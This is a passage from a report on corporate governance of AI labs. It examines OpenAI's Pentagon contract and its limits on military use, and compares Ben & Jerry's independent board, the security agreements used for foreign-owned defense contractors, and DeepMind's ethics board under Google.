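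The contract's wording was weaker than that list. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic had wanted a limit that applied even where the law allowed such weapons. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen the limit. That helps, but the limit still covers only uses that government rules already prohibited.

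OpenAI's practical safeguards are arguably stronger than Anthropic's, which relied on the military's promise. If OpenAI does control the filters on its models inside a classified network, it can block forbidden requests. Because the network is secret, outsiders can't check how well this works.

On March 2, after several days of criticism, Altman announced amendments. The new wording prohibited the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the models. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the original announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." The amendments did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

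### Who wanted the Pentagon agreement

OpenAI announced its February funding round, mostly funded by Amazon and Nvidia, on the same day as its Pentagon agreement. But a round of that size takes months to negotiate, while OpenAI reached the agreement in a few days, after Anthropic's own talks with the Pentagon had begun to fail. None of the round's published terms mention military work.

Microsoft stood to gain more than either from OpenAI winning the work, yet its court brief in March opposed mass surveillance of Americans. If Microsoft was privately urging OpenAI to accept whatever the Pentagon wanted, its public position was different.

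OpenAI had enough reasons of its own to make the February agreement with the Pentagon. It could take over some of Claude's classified work. The money was small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the administration's goodwill was valuable, and Hegseth had just shown what could happen to a lab that refused. These reasons would have applied even if none of OpenAI's investors had defense business. The March amendments also gave the Pentagon slightly less than it had in February, which is the opposite of what an investor worried about its own defense contracts would have wanted.

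No known facts link either change in OpenAI's military policy to an investor. The lab's commercial and political interests explain both changes, and investors with defense business had no need to push for what OpenAI already wanted.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. The answer matters because directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, so they could weigh the revenue, the goodwill and the investors only if they treated the contract as ordinary business. The deal was made quickly, so the committee probably had little time for a thorough review. California's attorney general could find out whether the committee reviewed the contract, since OpenAI has agreed to make senior managers available to meet the office every quarter.

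## Independent boards and security directors at other companies

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's restructured Foundation have short records, but three other attempts to keep certain decisions out of an owner's hands go back further. Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's an independent board when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. The US government requires many foreign owners of defense contractors to accept directors it has approved. DeepMind, a London AI lab, reportedly obtained limits on military use when Google bought it in 2014.

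These owners controlled their companies outright, so they had far more formal power than Amazon has at Anthropic. How well the people meant to protect those decisions could resist an owner might depend on who appointed them, paid them, and could remove them, and on who could sue or punish the owner for breaking the agreement.

### The board that Unilever accepted

Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, which had a long record of political activism. A Ben & Jerry's spokesman said that two of its directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if Unilever violated the agreement (Clark, 2000, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*).

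*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the fullest account of the powers of Ben & Jerry's board. Nine of the board's 11 seats were for independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. For example, it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

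Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff. So the board could forbid some things, but it had no employees of its own to carry out its decisions.

The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says that it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that Unilever then agreed to keep it open. If so, the arrangement allowed the board to win a decision that cost Unilever a moderate amount of money.

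### The dispute over the occupied territories

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would let the license of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. The company also promised in the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Its chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that promise against the board's wishes. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids businesses that sell in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements, so the promise would have been hard to keep.

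More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, which is less than 1% of Unilever's market value at the time, about $150 billion.

Unilever's shares lost much more than that. Fried and Reiter report a fall of almost $10 billion within a short period, and Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The boycott probably explains only part of either figure. Unilever reported disappointing results in the same month, as commodity prices rose, and its failed bid for a consumer health business later angered investors.

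Even a small part of those losses would have exceeded the $326 million that Unilever had paid for all of Ben & Jerry's. Under the break-even condition, a sole owner overrides its company when the owner's losses elsewhere are greater than the harm to the company. Unilever was in that position, but Amazon is not, based on its known defense revenue.

This is also the closest precedent for Hegseth's threat against Anthropic's suppliers. Governments punished a parent company for a subsidiary's ethical position, and the parent then overrode the subsidiary. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board could block the chief executive's licensing decisions, but Unilever made this deal itself.

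Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. The directors also complained that Unilever had refused to pay them. The two sides settled that December, and the sale to Zinger stood. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and, in a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or help the farmers who grow them.

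### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and, later, criticism of President Trump. They also accused it of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September, writing in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) that the brand had lost its independence.

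Unilever was by then moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and completed the split in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's then barred anyone who had served more than nine years from re-election to its board (The Shelby Report, 2025). The rule counted past service, so it excluded the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned after Magnum told them to sign its code of conduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight directors had gone by January, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever.

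The agreement barred the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the others requested it in writing. Magnum says these directors had become ineligible. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the directors' side, calls this a breach. It also quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's former chief counsel, who had said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

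Magnum presents the changes as good governance. It has accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued both companies for defamation and says they are attacking her for supporting Palestinian rights. Even if Magnum is right about Mittal, her conduct would not explain why it needed a rule that also removed two other directors.

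On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judge found the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (DairyReporter, 2026) quotes the ruling's description of the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively." The judge therefore did not have to decide whether Unilever had censored Ben & Jerry's.

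This seems to contradict what the spokesman told Clark in 2000, but he mentioned only two directors. The sale also gave two board seats to an investment group, Meadowbrook Lane Capital, and its directors may have been the two with the right to sue. If so, most of the people responsible for the mission could never enforce it on the company's behalf. They can still sue for themselves over missed payments and challenge the new eligibility rules.

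Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and indicated that it would replace the foundation, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Ben Cohen, the other founder, says the company appointed them improperly, while the company says it followed the merger agreement. The foundation expects to close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, an account that Magnum disputes (Brady (2026), *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The brand's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026, so Magnum has not obviously lost customers over the fight.

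### The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that took investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. Critics usually worry that such guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive to focus on results. At worst, the guardians cause "double trouble," harming both the investors and the mission.

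They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end the Israeli licensee's business but left him with permanent rights. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. They think guardians are more careful when investors can override them. Fried told Gioino that guardians who can be thrown out will "back off" when investors strongly object.

The argument about Ben & Jerry's is persuasive as far as the licensee goes. The directors fought an owner that had more money, controlled the staff and could sell the rights without their consent, so they should have seen that they might lose. But the paper treats them as guardians whom the owner couldn't dismiss, and Magnum removed them all within about two months of the split. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this problem in a footnote and reply that the directors are challenging their removal and that everyone had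 treated them as irremovable for more than four years. That is true, but the removal suggests that the directors' lack of protection was as much a problem as their excess of power.

The paper's evidence is also thin. It consists of two failures, and the one at Ben & Jerry's came after 20 years without an open conflict. Fried also discloses a possible conflict of interest, having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. The paper doesn't say for which side.

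An investor override wouldn't have helped the board achieve its aim. If Unilever could have dismissed the directors in 2021, they might have kept quiet, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the settlements with less conflict. Similarly, an AI lab's board facing an override might drop a limit on military use before the dispute became public. Fried and Reiter accept that an override weakens guardians' ability to protect their mission. Their description of Anthropic's override is out of date, since the founders and employees now hold it.

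The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter say the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and charity, and that the charter called it "nonpartisan." The foundation argues in its brief that Ben & Jerry's was campaigning on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. Because the mandate was vague, the directors could extend their authority to a foreign conflict and the owner could say they had exceeded it. OpenAI could have a similar argument over whether a Pentagon contract is a "safety and security" issue.

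### Foreign owners of American defense contractors

The Pentagon buys from many companies with foreign owners, and some of the work is secret. It doesn't want a British or Italian parent company to see that work or interfere with it. Its rules for secret contracts apply when a foreign interest has the power, "whether or not exercised," to direct a company in ways that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or other means.

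The standard disclosure form also covers a company's dependence on outsiders, including foreign debts, contracts with foreigners, and any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of its revenue. Amazon is American, so none of this applies to its stake in Anthropic. If Amazon were foreign, its notes and its computing contract with Anthropic would belong on the form.

When a foreign owner controls the contractor, the government usually requires one of two agreements:

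- **Special security agreement.** The owner keeps a representative on the board, but outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors are American citizens with security clearances and normally no earlier ties to the owner or the contractor.
- **Proxy agreement.** The owner hands nearly all of its voting rights to a few cleared Americans, who run the company as if they owned it. The owner still receives the profits and must approve a small number of major steps, such as a merger, a sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing.

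Suppose a British company buys an American radar maker under a special security agreement. The British parent nominates the outside directors, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must approve them. These directors and the American company's cleared executives form a permanent security committee. If an engineer from the parent wants to visit the radar factory, the American company must follow an approved procedure and keep a record. Separate plans cover email, shared computer systems and services that the parent provides.

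The parent can ask to replace an outside director, but the government's standard terms require DCSA's consent and an approved successor. Proxy holders are harder to remove because the owner generally has to show serious misconduct. The American company pays both, so their pay ultimately comes out of the owner's profits.

The directors can enforce the agreement without suing the owner. They must report violations to DCSA, which inspects the company and receives a compliance report every year. If the agency finds a serious breach, it can invalidate the company's facility clearance, the approval it needs for classified work. The company then can't win new classified contracts and may lose the ones it has. If the company is a radar maker with few other customers, the owner could lose most of the value of its investment.

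The evidence that these agreements work is encouraging but incomplete. BAE Systems, a British arms company, has run a large American business under a special security agreement for many years. Mike Turner, its chief executive in the mid-2000s, said the British leaders saw the American business's financial results but could not see many of its technologies and programs. BAE had an interest in saying this, but the Pentagon has kept giving the subsidiary sensitive work.

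Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, was more critical in 2005. It reported that the agency then in charge didn't know how many contractors were operating under such protections and didn't systematically collect information about their foreign business dealings. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protection was in place. An owner that knew about these inspection failures would have had less to fear. There is no public count of how often parent companies have tried to interfere or how often the directors stopped them.

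These directors also have an easier job than Ben & Jerry's board did. They protect a defined body of information and technology, and the owner wants them to succeed because its American business depends on the clearance.

### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, later said that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to create an ethics board. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* described a separate agreement that would give this board control of DeepMind's core technology if the lab ever built artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

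Google never published the agreement or the board's membership, so outsiders can't tell who could remove the members or whether anyone could sue if Google ignored them. DeepMind's founders may have had contractual rights, but they worked for Google and needed its money. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

DeepMind's founders seem to have wanted stronger protection. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told staff that spring. Google had paid for the lab and was increasingly using its research, so it had little reason to give up control. The founders were in the best position to demand independence before the sale.

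In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, which at the time used AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed that promise. In a joint post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The previous year, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter unsuccessfully asking Google to end its military contracts. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, a model that DeepMind helped build.

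This is the clearest case of a company with defense business loosening the limits on an AI lab it owns. Google won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract a little over two years before it dropped the promise. But there is no public evidence that Google overruled Hassabis, who defended the change. He may have changed his mind as AI became more important to governments, or he may have accepted a decision he couldn't stop. Google also had competitive reasons for the change, because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with the military by then.

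Google's 2018 promise depended entirely on its employees' willingness to protest or leave, because no customer, regulator or court could enforce it.

### Why the security agreements lasted

| Arrangement | Who appoints the guardians | Who can remove them | Who pays them | Who can act against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board before 2026 | The independent directors | A majority of the independent directors, but Magnum made them ineligible | Ben & Jerry's or its owner | The directors, for a few kinds of breach |
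| Special security agreement | The owner, with government approval | The owner, with government approval | The American company | The government, by withdrawing the clearance |
| Proxy agreement | The owner, with government approval | The owner, for serious misconduct and with government approval | The American company | The government, by withdrawing the clearance |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though Google funded the lab | Nobody publicly known |

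Ben & Jerry's directors had the most formal independence, because they chose each other and the owner, Unilever, had no say. Security directors are much closer to the owner, which nominates and pays them. Yet the security agreements have lasted, so the method of appointment probably matters less than whether an outsider can punish the owner. Unilever risked a lawsuit if it ignored the board, but American states were already punishing it for the board's decision.

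California's attorney general is an outside enforcer of this kind for OpenAI and doesn't depend on Microsoft or Amazon for money. The penalty is less certain than the loss of a clearance, and a court case would be slower. Anthropic's trust has no such enforcer, but Amazon can't rewrite Anthropic's rules on who may be a director the way Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's.

Neither lab could protect a limit on military use just by copying the security agreements. Owners comply with those agreements because they fear losing the Pentagon's business, but in a dispute like Anthropic's, the Pentagon is the customer demanding that the limit be removed. Another body, such as a state attorney general or a court applying a federal law, would have to enforce the limit. A cloud company would also have to fear that body's penalty more than it fears angering the Defense Department.
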